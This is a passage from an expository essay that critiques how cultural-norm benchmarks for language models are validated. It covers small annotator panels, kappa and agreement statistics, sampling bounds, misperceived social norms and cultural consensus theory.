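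Rao and colleagues had crowd workers check 300 of the stories, an average of four per country. For each story, the workers checked that the rule came from the Cultural Atlas text, that a broader value, such as respect for the host's effort, was a fair summary of the rule, that the value fitted the source text, that the story depended on the rule, and that the answer followed from both. Workers can do all of this well without knowing the country. If Egyptians no longer expect guests to leave food, a story based on that rule still passes all five checks, because they only compare the Cultural Atlas text and the parts of the story with one another.

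On average, the workers endorsed 84.2% of what they checked. This figure measures how faithfully GPT-4 turned one text into another. The evidence that the norms themselves hold comes from the earlier interviews with community members and reviews by religious leaders and academics that went into the Cultural Atlas.

A smaller test checked the norms more directly. Three graduate students each from India, China and South Korea read 12 stories about their own country and judged whether the character had behaved acceptably. They were given the broad value behind each story but not the specific rule. Their majority answers matched the dataset's in 91.6% of cases, which is some evidence that they recognised the rules, since they had to supply the rules themselves to answer correctly. The test covered 36 stories from three of the dataset's 75 countries.

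The builders of *CultureForest* told their three validators to judge by the norm in front of them and not by their own knowledge. All three gave the same label in 98.1% of cases, which is unsurprising for a reading task with a clear answer. The builders also needed to know how binding each norm is, since a ban on pork in a Muslim community is stricter than a preference for chopsticks in China. Judging this requires knowledge of the culture, and they used language models for it instead of people. They asked three models whether it is ever acceptable in the country to break the norm, and discarded the norm if any model answered "yes".

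NormAd and CultureForest also share a source, the Cultural Atlas. A mistake there could appear in both datasets, so finding a norm in both doesn't make it more certain than finding it in one.

### How screening narrows a panel

Dataset builders who want local knowledge have to make sure that their validators have it. Paid online workers may claim a nationality they don't have, so Qiu and colleagues checked whether each candidate's last name was common in the culture. They then hired the first three people who met all their criteria.

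Such a check can exclude people who belong to the culture. In CASA, which covers 17 countries including Brazil, a Brazilian of Japanese descent might fail, as might a woman who took a foreign husband's name. The knowledge graph's rule that both parents must be natives who live in the country excludes the children of immigrants. VideoNorms required annotators raised with a single language, and all three of its Chinese annotators grew up with Mandarin, although many people in China first learn another Chinese language or a minority language at home.

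Each of these tests makes it more likely that a validator knows the country's mainstream customs, but together they select people whose lives match the usual picture of the country. The builders then ask these people whether that picture is right, so a rule that holds only in the majority's homes will look universal to them.

Recruitment unintentionally narrows the panels further. Tonga and colleagues required their evaluators to be proficient in English and to have at least a high-school education, but all ten had degrees, including three with doctorates or postdoctoral experience. The six VideoNorms annotators all had bachelor's degrees and were between 25 and 29 years old. Neither panel is evidence of whether older people with less formal education would recognise the same rules.

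Annotators with similar backgrounds can still disagree. The three Chinese annotators of VideoNorms were alike in age, education and language, yet all three agreed on only 14.2% of the 500 Chinese items. The three Americans agreed on 54.0% of theirs. Full agreement was difficult because annotators could rewrite the norm, the people it applied to and the description of the scene, and all of these had to match.

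### What agreement figures measure

Builders usually report *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often annotators give the same label. Two people who say "yes" to nearly everything will often agree by chance, so many builders use a measure that corrects for this. The best known is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but handed out the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Take two validators who judge ten norms for country X:

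| Their labels | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept all ten | 100% | 100% | 0/0, undefined |
| One accepts all ten, the other rejects one | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Each rejects one, but not the same one | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |
| Both reject the same one | 100% | 82% | 1 |

When both raters accept every norm, chance alone would also produce full agreement, and the formula for kappa divides zero by zero. This happened in some of the countries in CulturalPersonas, so Dey and colleagues reported plain agreement between the two students instead, which was at least 0.9 in all six countries. That was sensible, but with ten norms per country, agreement can be 0.9 while kappa is 0, as the second row shows.

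Kappa measures whether annotators sort items the same way, so it needs a list that contains both good and bad items. If the dataset's builder has already removed the bad ones, kappa will be low or undefined even if the annotators judge carefully. Plain agreement can be high even when validators are careless, because two who click "yes" without reading agree perfectly. To catch careless validators, Tonga and colleagues hid five items with known answers in each set and required at least four correct responses. Hiding some invented norms among the real ones would also show whether the panel can spot a false one.

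The choice of formula can greatly change the result. Varimalla and colleagues avoided ordinary kappa because television characters mostly follow norms, which makes one label far more common than the other. They used a version that assumes each label is equally likely by chance, so with two labels, chance agreement is always 50%. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.8, whereas Cohen's formula gave 0 in the second row above.

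The paper's own figures show the effect. For *The Best Partner*, a Chinese workplace drama, the text gives a kappa of 0.95, but a results table lists 0.66 as Fleiss's kappa, a common measure of agreement among three or more annotators. Both could be correct if the annotators agreed about 97.5% of the time and about 96% of all labels marked the character as following the norm. A reader who saw only the 0.95 would judge the panel very differently from one who saw only the 0.66.

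These kappas also cover only the items on which the annotators had agreed about which norm the scene involved. They leave out disagreement over the norm itself, which was much more common among the Chinese annotators. All three gave different answers for 40.8% of the Chinese items.

Filtering then hides how much less often the Chinese annotators agreed than the American ones. The final VideoNorms benchmark has similar numbers of items for each country, 273 American and 269 Chinese. The American annotators had been unanimous on about 276 items, enough to supply all the American items in the benchmark. The Chinese annotators had been unanimous on only 71, so two extra annotators had to settle disagreements on at least 198 of the Chinese items, or nearly three-quarters.

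Even a perfect kappa would not show that the norms are representative. If both validators for a country are students from its capital, they may agree on every norm because they share the capital's customs.

### An audit of the field

In October 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues published a critical reading of 20 cultural benchmarks. They describe six recurring faults:

- drawing on online platforms whose users are mostly Western, urban and male
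- treating countries as cultures
- treating individual annotators as representatives of a culture
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
- assuming agreement where people disagree
- removing the context of a situation

Their table marks 16 benchmarks, including CASA and NormAd, as having the third fault. Besides objecting to small panels, they argue that an annotator's label reflects the annotator's own relationship with a tradition, and that little is known about how annotators' social positions affect what these datasets count as culture.

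The count of 16 out of 20 is not an estimate for the field, because the authors chose the benchmarks by hand and marked the faults by their own reading. The count is also inexact. The table has 21 rows, not 20. One is for CoCo-LM, which the paper describes as a test of how people act out culture in conversation, but the reference is to a method for pretraining language models. The text lists LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, among the benchmarks with the annotator fault and adds that its builders rarely report who the annotators were, but the table does not mark it with that fault. Removing CoCo-LM and following the text on LLM-GLOBE would give 17 out of 20.

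Some of the table's marks are also debatable. It does not mark CASA and NormAd as treating countries as cultures, although both label every norm with a country. It marks NormAd down for its annotators, but these crowd workers from three countries mostly compared texts and did not represent Egypt or any other country. If anyone represents Egyptians in NormAd, it is the people interviewed for the Cultural Atlas. The list also includes tests of social stereotypes, such as BBQ, that were not built to verify any country's customs.

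The main criticism still stands. It is supported in the cases of CASA and CulturalPersonas, whose builders describe panels of two or three people deciding what counted as a country's norm. But the audit gives the same mark to quite different practices, so a reader has to check each dataset to learn what its annotators did.

### Why builders check this way

Cost is the reason dataset builders give most openly for limited checking. Rao and colleagues checked only 300 stories because of cost. Varimalla and colleagues write that their budget allowed three annotators per country and that they do not claim these annotators are representative. Using three annotators for each of the 75 countries in NormAd would have meant finding, screening and training 225 people.

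Suitable evaluators are also scarce. Tonga and colleagues chose their five countries partly because they could find native evaluators there. A later test needed evaluators to rate stories, and they had enough for only three of the countries. The countries that most need a check may therefore be the least likely to get one, because a team with no contacts in a country will tend to leave it out or rely on a text about it.

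Many builders also want only to remove errors, not to measure how many people hold a norm, so their aim is more modest than their critics assume. In a pilot for VideoNorms, annotators who had to write norms from scratch were slow and unlikely to agree, because each clip had so many possible norms. Varimalla and colleagues therefore had a model propose norms and the annotators correct them, and they say the dataset aims at correctness rather than coverage.

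This check was effective at finding faults. The Chinese annotators changed the wording of the norm in 57.9% of cases and the Americans in 17.0%. Without the check, a large share of the Chinese entries would have been published in a form that people from China found wrong or incomplete. The method's drawback is that annotators who start from a model's draft may keep parts of it that they would never have written themselves. Two or three people can find such faults, but how much more they can do depends on the kind of norm they are judging.

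Dataset labels rarely include the limits that the builders acknowledge. Rao and colleagues, who built NormAd from the Cultural Atlas, state that the Atlas captures only the dominant narrative in each country and leaves out variation between regions and classes. A developer who downloads NormAd sees a story and a rule labelled with a country, such as "Egypt", without that caveat.

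## What a few people with lived experience can establish

People who grew up in a culture notice mistakes that outsiders don't know to look for. In a GPT-4 story about Amritsar, stalls near the Golden Temple, the holiest shrine in Sikhism, sell chicken tikka. A participant in a study of such stories pointed out that selling meat there would violate religious custom and could upset visitors. In another story, a wedding guest wears a *mundavalya*, a piece of Maharashtrian jewellery that only the bride and groom wear. Both details would probably convince an outsider, because they look like local knowledge. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) argues that researchers who evaluate cultures as outsiders risk overlooking problems they don't know exist.

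### What insiders notice

*TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models portray life in India. In the first stage, 24 participants read GPT-4 stories set in their own regions and marked whatever seemed wrong. The researchers sorted the comments into seven kinds of fault, including cultural inaccuracies, clichés and unlikely scenarios. In the second stage, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories that one of six models had set in a place they knew well. They marked 2,925 faults and found at least one in 88% of the stories.

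Only one person read each story, so the 88% measures how often a single insider objects to something, and a second reader might have disagreed. The figure also includes spelling mistakes and logical errors. In the English stories, annotators found an average of 0.8 cultural inaccuracies per story.

A quiz would have missed many of these faults. Bhagat and colleagues turned the annotators' comments into 1,683 questions and gave them to the same six models, which answered an average of 77% of the English questions correctly. The models did about as well on questions drawn from their own mistakes. A model can therefore answer a question about a fact correctly and still misuse that fact in a story, and only a knowledgeable reader would notice the error.

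Insiders can also notice when something is missing. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, asked 19 people from five African communities to judge AI-generated picture stories about living with diabetes. Some stories contained plain errors, such as treating *umxhentso*, a traditional Xhosa dance, as a food. Participants from three communities independently objected to *sadza*, a Zimbabwean dish, in stories about Kenyans and South Africans. But participants also complained about stories with no obvious mistakes, including one that "anybody from any culture could narrate", which an outsider checking each detail would have passed.

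Language models were a poor substitute for these readers. Participants from Mozambique's Xichangana community gave the stories they read an average of 24.5 points out of 100, while the five models that Ochieng and colleagues tested as judges scored them 35 to 45 points higher. The participants did not agree closely on which stories were worse, but they broadly agreed that the stories were poor. One participant noticed that the stories used the gerund as Brazilian Portuguese does.

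Standpoint theory offers an explanation for what insiders notice. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò cites an encyclopedia's summary of the theory as three claims: knowledge depends on social position, marginalised people have an advantage in gaining some kinds of knowledge, and research should reflect both facts. Táíwò also cites Liam Kofi Bright's argument that these claims follow from ordinary empiricism, given a plausible account of how society affects what people are likely to look for and find.

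*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), a study of image generators, gives examples of this advantage. The researchers recruited 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh for two rounds of focus groups. Participants first discussed what makes a portrayal good or bad and suggested prompts, then judged the resulting images. Bangladeshi participants noticed that images for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text. One of them described always being mistaken for an Indian, an experience that could teach someone to notice the difference.

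Some differences are visible only to certain insiders. A participant from a Dalit community, the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, noticed problems that another Indian viewer might have missed. She saw that images of "Indian cultural dancers" favoured upper-caste dances and left out the folk dancers of marginalised castes. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali, she recognised the celebration as an upper-caste one.

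Even a very small panel can be good at catching errors. If each member has a 50% chance of noticing a particular mistake, and they read independently, at least one of three people will catch it 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time. But if the mistake concerns Dalit customs and nobody on the panel knows them, adding a fourth person with the same background won't help.

### Refuting a claim and counting people

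In one of the GPT-4 stories, filter coffee was "a staple in every South Indian household". A participant in Bhagat and colleagues' study replied that people there do drink coffee, but not always filter coffee, and that many prefer tea. The point about filter coffee is enough to refute the sentence, because a single household that doesn't keep it makes "every" false. Many people may well prefer tea, but one person's experience can't establish how many do.

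The same asymmetry applies to guests in country X:

| Claim | What one credible insider can do |
|---|---|
| Everyone in X refuses food twice | Refute it with one example of a guest who doesn't |
| Nobody in X refuses food twice | Refute it with one example of a guest who does |
| Most people in X refuse food twice | Offer an informed guess |

The counterexample an insider needs depends on the claim. A guest who accepts the first offer refutes "everyone refuses twice", but to refute "everyone in X knows the rule", the insider would have to name an adult there who has never heard of it.

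The insider's reasons matter too. If a validator only marked the coffee sentence "incorrect", the dataset's builder wouldn't know whether to delete it or change "every" to "many". AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend letting annotators express ambiguity, tell stories and disagree instead of requiring a yes or no answer.

Insiders' corrections can also be wrong. When Bhagat and colleagues had two people check the same quiz question, the two gave different verdicts on the answer about 18% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from GPT-4.1's drafting of the questions, which it based on the annotators' comments. Once an insider has raised an issue, other evidence can often settle it. For example, a dictionary can confirm that *umxhentso* is a dance, but few outsiders would have thought to look the word up.

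### What a unanimous panel shows

Suppose a dataset builder asks n randomly chosen adults from country X whether the rule is to refuse food twice. If a share p of all adults there would say yes, the chance that all n say yes is pⁿ. With p = 30%, three adults would all say yes only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so three yes answers out of three are fairly good evidence that the true share is higher than 30%.

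By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that remains is the solution of pⁿ = 0.05, which is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of adults who would say yes. The table also shows the probability, 0.8ⁿ, that a random panel of n people would include nobody from a 20% minority.

| Panel size | Lower bound if all say yes | Chance of missing a 20% minority |
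|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 64% |
| 3 | 37% | 51% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% |
| 59 | 95% | Almost 0 |

Three yeses are what we would expect if everyone in X knew the rule, so a low bound doesn't mean that few people know it. But three yeses are also compatible with a rule that only 37% of adults would confirm. The builder needs five people who all say yes to rule out, at this level of confidence, that most adults would say no, and needs to ask 14 to have less than a 5% chance of missing a 20% minority.

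Many dataset builders don't require validators to be unanimous. If they keep every norm that at least two of three validators accept, a norm that only 40% of adults accept will be kept 35% of the time (0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6).

When the list of candidate norms is long, a few validators can also approve many contested norms by chance. Suppose a language model drafts 200 norms, each accepted by half the population. Three random validators will all accept a given norm one time in eight, so about 25 of the 200 will get unanimous approval. A reader who sees only those 25 will see perfect agreement and can't tell that half the population rejects each norm.

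The bounds treat the validators' answers as 3 or 10 draws from the population and use no other information. Anthropologists who argue that a few informants can be enough also assume that the informants rely on a shared body of knowledge.

### Who ends up on the panel

The arithmetic so far assumes a random panel, but builders usually find validators through universities, colleagues or online platforms. Suppose graduates are a fifth of adults in X, and 80% of them endorse a norm, compared with 30% of everyone else. Then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of all adults endorse it. Three random adults would all endorse the norm 6% of the time, compared with 51% for three random graduates.

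Recruiting more graduates makes the result more precise but no more accurate:

| Panel | Expected result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 random adults | 40% | ±18 points |
| 300 random adults | 40% | ±6 points |
| 300 graduates | 80% | ±5 points |

A builder who relied on the 300 graduates would report that between 75% and 85% of people endorse the norm, when the true figure is 40%. Even 30 randomly chosen adults would give a better estimate. Weighting can't correct the graduates' answers, because the panel includes no one without a degree. The builder could instead recruit 150 graduates and 150 non-graduates and weight their answers by each group's share of the population. This would give the right figure on average, with a margin of about 6 points, if the 150 non-graduates were typical of people without degrees.

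*How Are Gender Norms Perceived?* (Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 60 countries in which 88.8% of women in Jordan, but only 57.5% of men, agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home. At those rates, three randomly chosen Jordanian women would all agree 70% of the time, and three randomly chosen Jordanian men 19% of the time. A dataset builder who recruited three people could therefore publish very different impressions of Jordan depending on whether women or men responded.

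Community studies can also draw on a narrow group of people. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may largely reflect the upper-class and urban parts of South Asia. All 36 had to speak English, and 17 were academic researchers. In Bhagat and colleagues' first stage, everyone came from one academic institution in India, and the average age was about 24. Their second stage reached much further, with 38 of the 108 annotators from places of fewer than 100,000 people. That breadth makes someone more likely to spot a local error, but an average of one or two annotators per place is too few to show how common a custom is there.

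### How well people know their own society

People can misjudge what others think, even when they know each other. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and the average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In private, 87% agreed. The researchers then offered rewards for accurate guesses about how many others in the group had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

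The misjudgement was more widespread in a national online survey of about 1,500 young married men, in which 82% agreed with the statement about women's work and 92% underestimated that figure. To test whether the men had overstated their support to please the researchers, the team used a method that hides individual answers. Each man reported only how many statements on a list he agreed with, and the researchers compared the counts for lists with and without the statement about women's work. This gave a very similar figure of 80%.

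The men also acted on their mistaken beliefs. The researchers told half of the Riyadh participants how many men in their group had really agreed. All participants then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the men who were told the number chose the service, compared with 23% of those who weren't.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. A validator's accuracy on one question may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on a closely related one.

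The survey of 60 countries shows that the problem extends beyond Saudi Arabia. Respondents gave their own view on women's freedom to work, then estimated how many of 100 random men and 100 random women in their country would agree. People underestimated support in every country. Average support was 91.3%, but the average guess was about 71%, which is 20.6 points too low. On average, people knew which side had the majority but thought the minority was more than three times its real size. A panel might therefore correctly report what most people think but misjudge how many people think it.

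There is no standard correction for this error because its direction varies by country. People underestimated support for employers giving women priority for leadership positions by 31.5 points in Bolivia and overestimated it by 20.1 points in Poland. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues attribute most of the error on both questions to people giving too much weight to minority views and exaggerating the differences between men and women.

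*Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?* (Iversen, Barooah and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of men and women from 903 households in 50 villages in rural Bangladesh. The researchers asked them for their own views on women's work, property and movement. They also asked them to guess the most common answer among other villagers, and rewarded correct guesses. People who held the majority view usually guessed correctly. Those in the minority tended to think that most people agreed with them, which psychologists call *false consensus*.

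For example, 45.4% of women approved of working outside the home, but 62.7% guessed that approval was the most common answer among other women. The two figures are not directly comparable, because if 45% of the women in a village approved and 55% disapproved, nobody who judged the village correctly would guess approval. Some of the apparent false consensus, in which women assume that others share their view, could also be accurate local knowledge, because women who approve may live in villages where more women approve.

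If people tend to see their own views as typical, the recruitment problem is worse. Three graduates who endorse a norm may also report that everyone else does. Asking them about other people instead of themselves would then correct only part of the bias.

Insiders probably know more about table manners than about the opinions in these studies, which people may keep to themselves. In another Saudi survey by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, men who often discussed women's employment with friends and relatives misjudged others' views only slightly, while men who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. People in X see guests refuse food at the table, so they have many chances to learn the rule. But they learn it mainly from the homes they visit, which may not be typical.

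An insider's knowledge can also go out of date. In a separate survey of about 3,500 households in the same part of Bangladesh, the share of men who approved of women owning fish ponds rose from 51.5% in 2021 to 63.6% in 2023, while support for women working full-time in fish farming fell among both men and women. A validator who moved abroad in 2021 could have missed both changes.

### Speaking for other people

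The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff (1991) asks in *The Problem of Speaking for Others* whether speaking for other people is ever valid and, if so, by what criteria. The question is most pressing when the speaker is unlike those people or more privileged than they are. In a dataset of cultural norms, the validators speak for their country when they accept a norm, and the builder speaks for the validators when publishing the norm under the country's name.

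Alcoff asks people who speak for others to examine how their own position affects what they say, to remain accountable for it and to consider its effects on the people they speak for. She does not recommend that people speak only for themselves in every case. If they did, a dataset could report that three graduates from the capital accept a rule, but nobody could say anything about villagers who never meet a researcher.

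Táíwò's essay is about the opposite habit, handing the decision to whichever member of the group is present. It opens with a journalist who offers to give up a story about racial injustice, assuming that Táíwò, who is Black, understands the subject better. But Táíwò is a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor community the journalist had in mind. The advantages that brought Táíwò into the conversation also made Táíwò's life different from the lives of the people in the story.

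Táíwò calls the places where people make such decisions "rooms", and argues that the people in them often differ systematically from those they are supposed to represent. American immigration law has favoured skilled workers since 1965, which helps explain why many Nigerian-Americans are highly educated. Táíwò contrasts the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans who have advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day. An American team looking for a Nigerian validator is far more likely to meet someone from the first group. If the team treats that person's views as representative of Nigeria, it may contribute to what Táíwò calls *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

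One defense of small panels is that the alternative is often no insider at all. Three graduates from X are likely to catch mistakes that a language model and a foreign research team would both miss. Táíwò accepts much of this, writing that deference is often an improvement on what came before and that the person in the room may well know more than the others there. He objects to treating the choice of who is in the room as fixed. A builder who can afford only three validators still has some choice about where to look for them.

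A person's education doesn't cancel the rest of their experience. The participant who noticed the missing Dalit dances in Qadri and colleagues' study was an academic. That made her unusual in her community, but she still knew things about it that other academics in the study might not have known. Her comments are good evidence that the images left something out, though they can't show how most Dalit families celebrate Diwali.

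There is also a moral reason to listen to insiders, whether or not they represent anyone else. People have an interest in how others portray them, and Táíwò notes that deference is a response to real experiences of being ignored or silenced. These are good reasons to include people from a culture in the work and to pay them, but they don't raise the lower bound for a panel of three above 37%.

Táíwò's preferred model is the campaign over the water in Flint, Michigan. The city changed its water source in April 2014, and within a month residents reported that the tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe, and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories and gave their neighbours kits for collecting samples, and the tests discredited the agency's report.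 The residents knew from experience that something was wrong with the water, but they needed samples from many homes to prove that it contained lead. The builder of a dataset could similarly ask a few insiders which entries look wrong, and then survey a broader sample to find out how many people recognise the disputed rules.

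## Cultural consensus theory and the case for small panels

Anthropologists often learn the rules of a society from a handful of people, and *cultural consensus theory* is the best argument that so few can be enough. If people who have not consulted one another give the same answers to many questions, they probably learned those answers from a common source. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this idea into a mathematical model that uses only the pattern of agreement to estimate the group's shared answers and how well each informant knows them.

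The anthropologist James Boster did fieldwork among the Aguaruna of Peru, who grow many kinds of manioc. He walked people through gardens and asked them to name each plant. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again, as one would expect if they agreed because they knew the names.

### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

The model makes three assumptions:

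- Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for every informant.
- Informants answer independently, so two of them match only because they know the answer or by chance.
- All questions are equally difficult, so an informant has the same chance of knowing the answer to each.

An informant's *competence*, written D, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses, and picks the right one of L options with probability 1/L. The probability of a correct answer is therefore D + (1 − D)/L. On yes-or-no questions, an informant with a competence of 0.7 is right 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85% of the time.

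A researcher in an unfamiliar society can't mark the answers, but can count how often two informants, i and j, give the same one. Both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ, in which case they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they match with probability 1/L. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

and rearranging this gives the match rate corrected for guessing:

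DᵢDⱼ = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

For yes-or-no questions, the right-hand side is 2M − 1. Suppose three people from country X answer 200 yes-or-no questions about table manners. A and B match on 172 of them, A and C on 145, and B and C on 140. The corrected rates are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying A's two rates and dividing by the third gives 0.72 × 0.45/0.40 = 0.81, which is A's competence squared, so A's competence is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C, even though the researcher doesn't know any of the correct answers.

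Three informants give three equations for three unknowns, so no equations are left over to test the assumptions. Four informants give six equations for four unknowns, and 24 give 276 for 24. With these larger panels, the equations will be inconsistent if the informants don't share one set of answers.

Factor analysis tests whether these assumptions hold. If they do, every entry in the table of corrected match rates is the product of two people's competences. The analysis finds the list of numbers whose products come closest to reproducing the table, called the first factor, and then a second list that best accounts for what is left. With a single answer key, the first factor should be several times as large as the second, and many researchers accept a ratio of three to one. The first factor should also contain no negative numbers, because a negative number would mean that someone tends to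 give the opposite of the shared answers.

### Working out the answers

After estimating each informant's competence, D, the researcher infers the shared answers by a weighted vote. On a yes-or-no question, each informant's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 + D)/(1 − D). An answer from someone with a competence of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 9, compared with only 1.5 for someone with a competence of 0.2.

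Romney and colleagues tested the model by giving 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge statements with known answers. The students' competence, estimated only from how often their answers matched one another, correlated at 0.93 with competence calculated from their real scores. The model recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It missed the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus, which is false but which most of the students believed. With a social rule, there is no outside fact to show that the majority is wrong.

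The researchers repeated the analysis with only four students, two who had done well and two who had done badly, and still recovered 37 of the 40 answers. A simple majority vote would have got 30 right and tied on the other ten. Breaking the ties by coin toss would have brought the expected total to 35, so the weighting added about two correct answers. Weighting matters more when informants differ in what they know and often disagree.

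With nine informants whose average competence is 0.7, the model classifies at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. Each of these informants multiplies the odds by 1.7/0.3, or about 5.7, so a lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to 1. Nine such people will produce a lead of at least three votes for the correct answer on about 97% of questions. The same calculation gives the number of informants needed at other levels of competence:

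| Average competence | Informants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

Romney and colleagues give no figures for competence below 0.5, because they designed the model for subjects on which people largely agree.

### Two kinds of confidence

Suppose three informants, each with a competence of 0.8, all say that the rule in X is to refuse food twice. The odds that this is the shared answer are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, so the model gives it a probability of 99.9%. Yet three yes answers from a random panel show, at 95% confidence, only that at least 37% of adults would say yes.

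The figures differ because the model considers only two possibilities. If refusing twice is the shared answer, 90% of people like these informants will say yes, because 80% know it and half of the rest guess it. If it isn't, only 10% will say yes. Sampling theory also has to consider every share in between:

| Share who would say yes | Chance that three people all say yes | Possible under the model? |
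|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9% | Yes, if this is the shared answer |
| 50% | 12.5% | No |
| 37% | 5.1% | No |
| 10% | 0.1% | Yes, if this isn't the shared answer |

Three yes answers are 729 times as likely under the first possibility as under the last, which is why the model gives such a high probability. The model assumes that nearly everyone draws on the same knowledge and estimates what that knowledge contains, not how many people would say yes. A visitor who wants to know the rule can use the 99.9% figure if that assumption holds, but a researcher who wants to know how many people accept the rule needs the 37% figure.

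The other questions supply the evidence for the assumption. If the informants agree on 200 questions about table manners in the way the model predicts, it is reasonable to treat table manners as shared knowledge among people like them. Three answers to a single question can't show this, even if all three are the same.

### Contagion and hot remedies in Guatemala

The test gave different results for two related subjects when applied to Susan Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people. She asked informants about 27 diseases, including which were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. Many writers had treated the hot-cold distinction as a belief shared across Latin America.

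| | Contagion | Hot or cold remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variation explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Variation explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Negative values in the first factor | None | 11 |

The answers about contagion fit a single answer key, with an average competence of 0.82. All 24 informants said that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious and that arthritis and diabetes, among others, weren't. The answers about remedies didn't fit a single key, because they had two factors of nearly equal size. Romney and colleagues checked whether two groups each had their own system, but the 12 informants with positive values didn't fit a single key either. The researchers concluded that the informants shared no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies. A claim in a dataset that people in this town treat diabetes with hot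 remedies would therefore have no good basis, even if three validators happened to accept it.

Passing the test supports the claim that the town has shared beliefs about contagion, but it doesn't show that each disease fits that pattern. The model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, including tonsillitis, which 14 informants called contagious and 10 didn't. At a competence of 0.82, about 9% of informants should miss the shared answer, or two people in 24. Ten is far too many to be chance. Either tonsillitis was harder to classify than the other diseases, or people in the town really disagreed about it.

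Romney and colleagues found in simulations that their method coped well overall with questions of unequal difficulty, but they advise against relying too much on its answer to any single question. This is a serious limit for a dataset of norms, because users take each entry on its own.

### How a panel can pass by mistake

A panel can reach a three-to-one ratio even when the country has no common rule on a fifth of the questions. Suppose half of the people in X live in the north and half in the south, and the two regions have the same rule on 80 of 100 questions about manners and opposite rules on the other 20. If a northerner and a southerner both know their own region's rules, their corrected match rate is 0.6 times that of two equally competent northerners. In a large panel drawn equally from both regions, the ratio of the first factor to the second is (1 + 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 4, so the panel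 passes. A panel of three random adults also has a one in four chance of coming entirely from one region, in which case it will probably be unanimous on many of the 20 disputed rules.

Validators who tend to say yes can also distort the model's estimates. Suppose three people know nothing about X and each accepts a random 90% of the norms they see. Any two of them match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. The corrected rate is 0.64, so the model estimates each person's competence at 0.8 and assigns a 99.9% probability to any norm that all three accept. The formula fails because it assumes that people who don't know the answer say yes and no equally often.

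Romney and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by covariance instead, which is not affected by a general tendency to say yes. Like kappa, this works only if the list contains false norms as well as true ones. Open questions also help, since people seldom guess the same wrong answer in their own words. When the researchers repeated the general-knowledge test in fill-in-the-blank form, one question was about as reliable as five true-or-false questions. A dataset builder could ask what a guest in X does when the host first offers food, without suggesting an answer.

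The published studies that use panels of two or three validators don't run this test, and their panels are too small for it. A fourth validator would make a check possible, but if all four had similar backgrounds, the model would count any mistake they shared as shared knowledge.

### Aunger's objections

The anthropologist Robert Aunger argued in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (1999) that the method can't reliably identify a group's shared beliefs. He used interviews about food avoidance with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He ran the analysis repeatedly, sometimes leaving out the youngest people and sometimes choosing different questions or coding the answers differently. The beliefs that came out as shared changed significantly from run to run. Random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group produced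 almost as much variation as samples from different groups.

Some of this would happen even if the method were sound. If young people avoid different foods from their elders, removing them should change the result. Aunger also concedes that his recoding and selection of data depart from the method's usual practice. The variation among random samples from a single group is harder to explain away, and a dataset builder with one small panel could not notice it. The article only summarises these tests and does not give the number of foods that changed category, so it is hard to judge how much the problem would affect a dataset.

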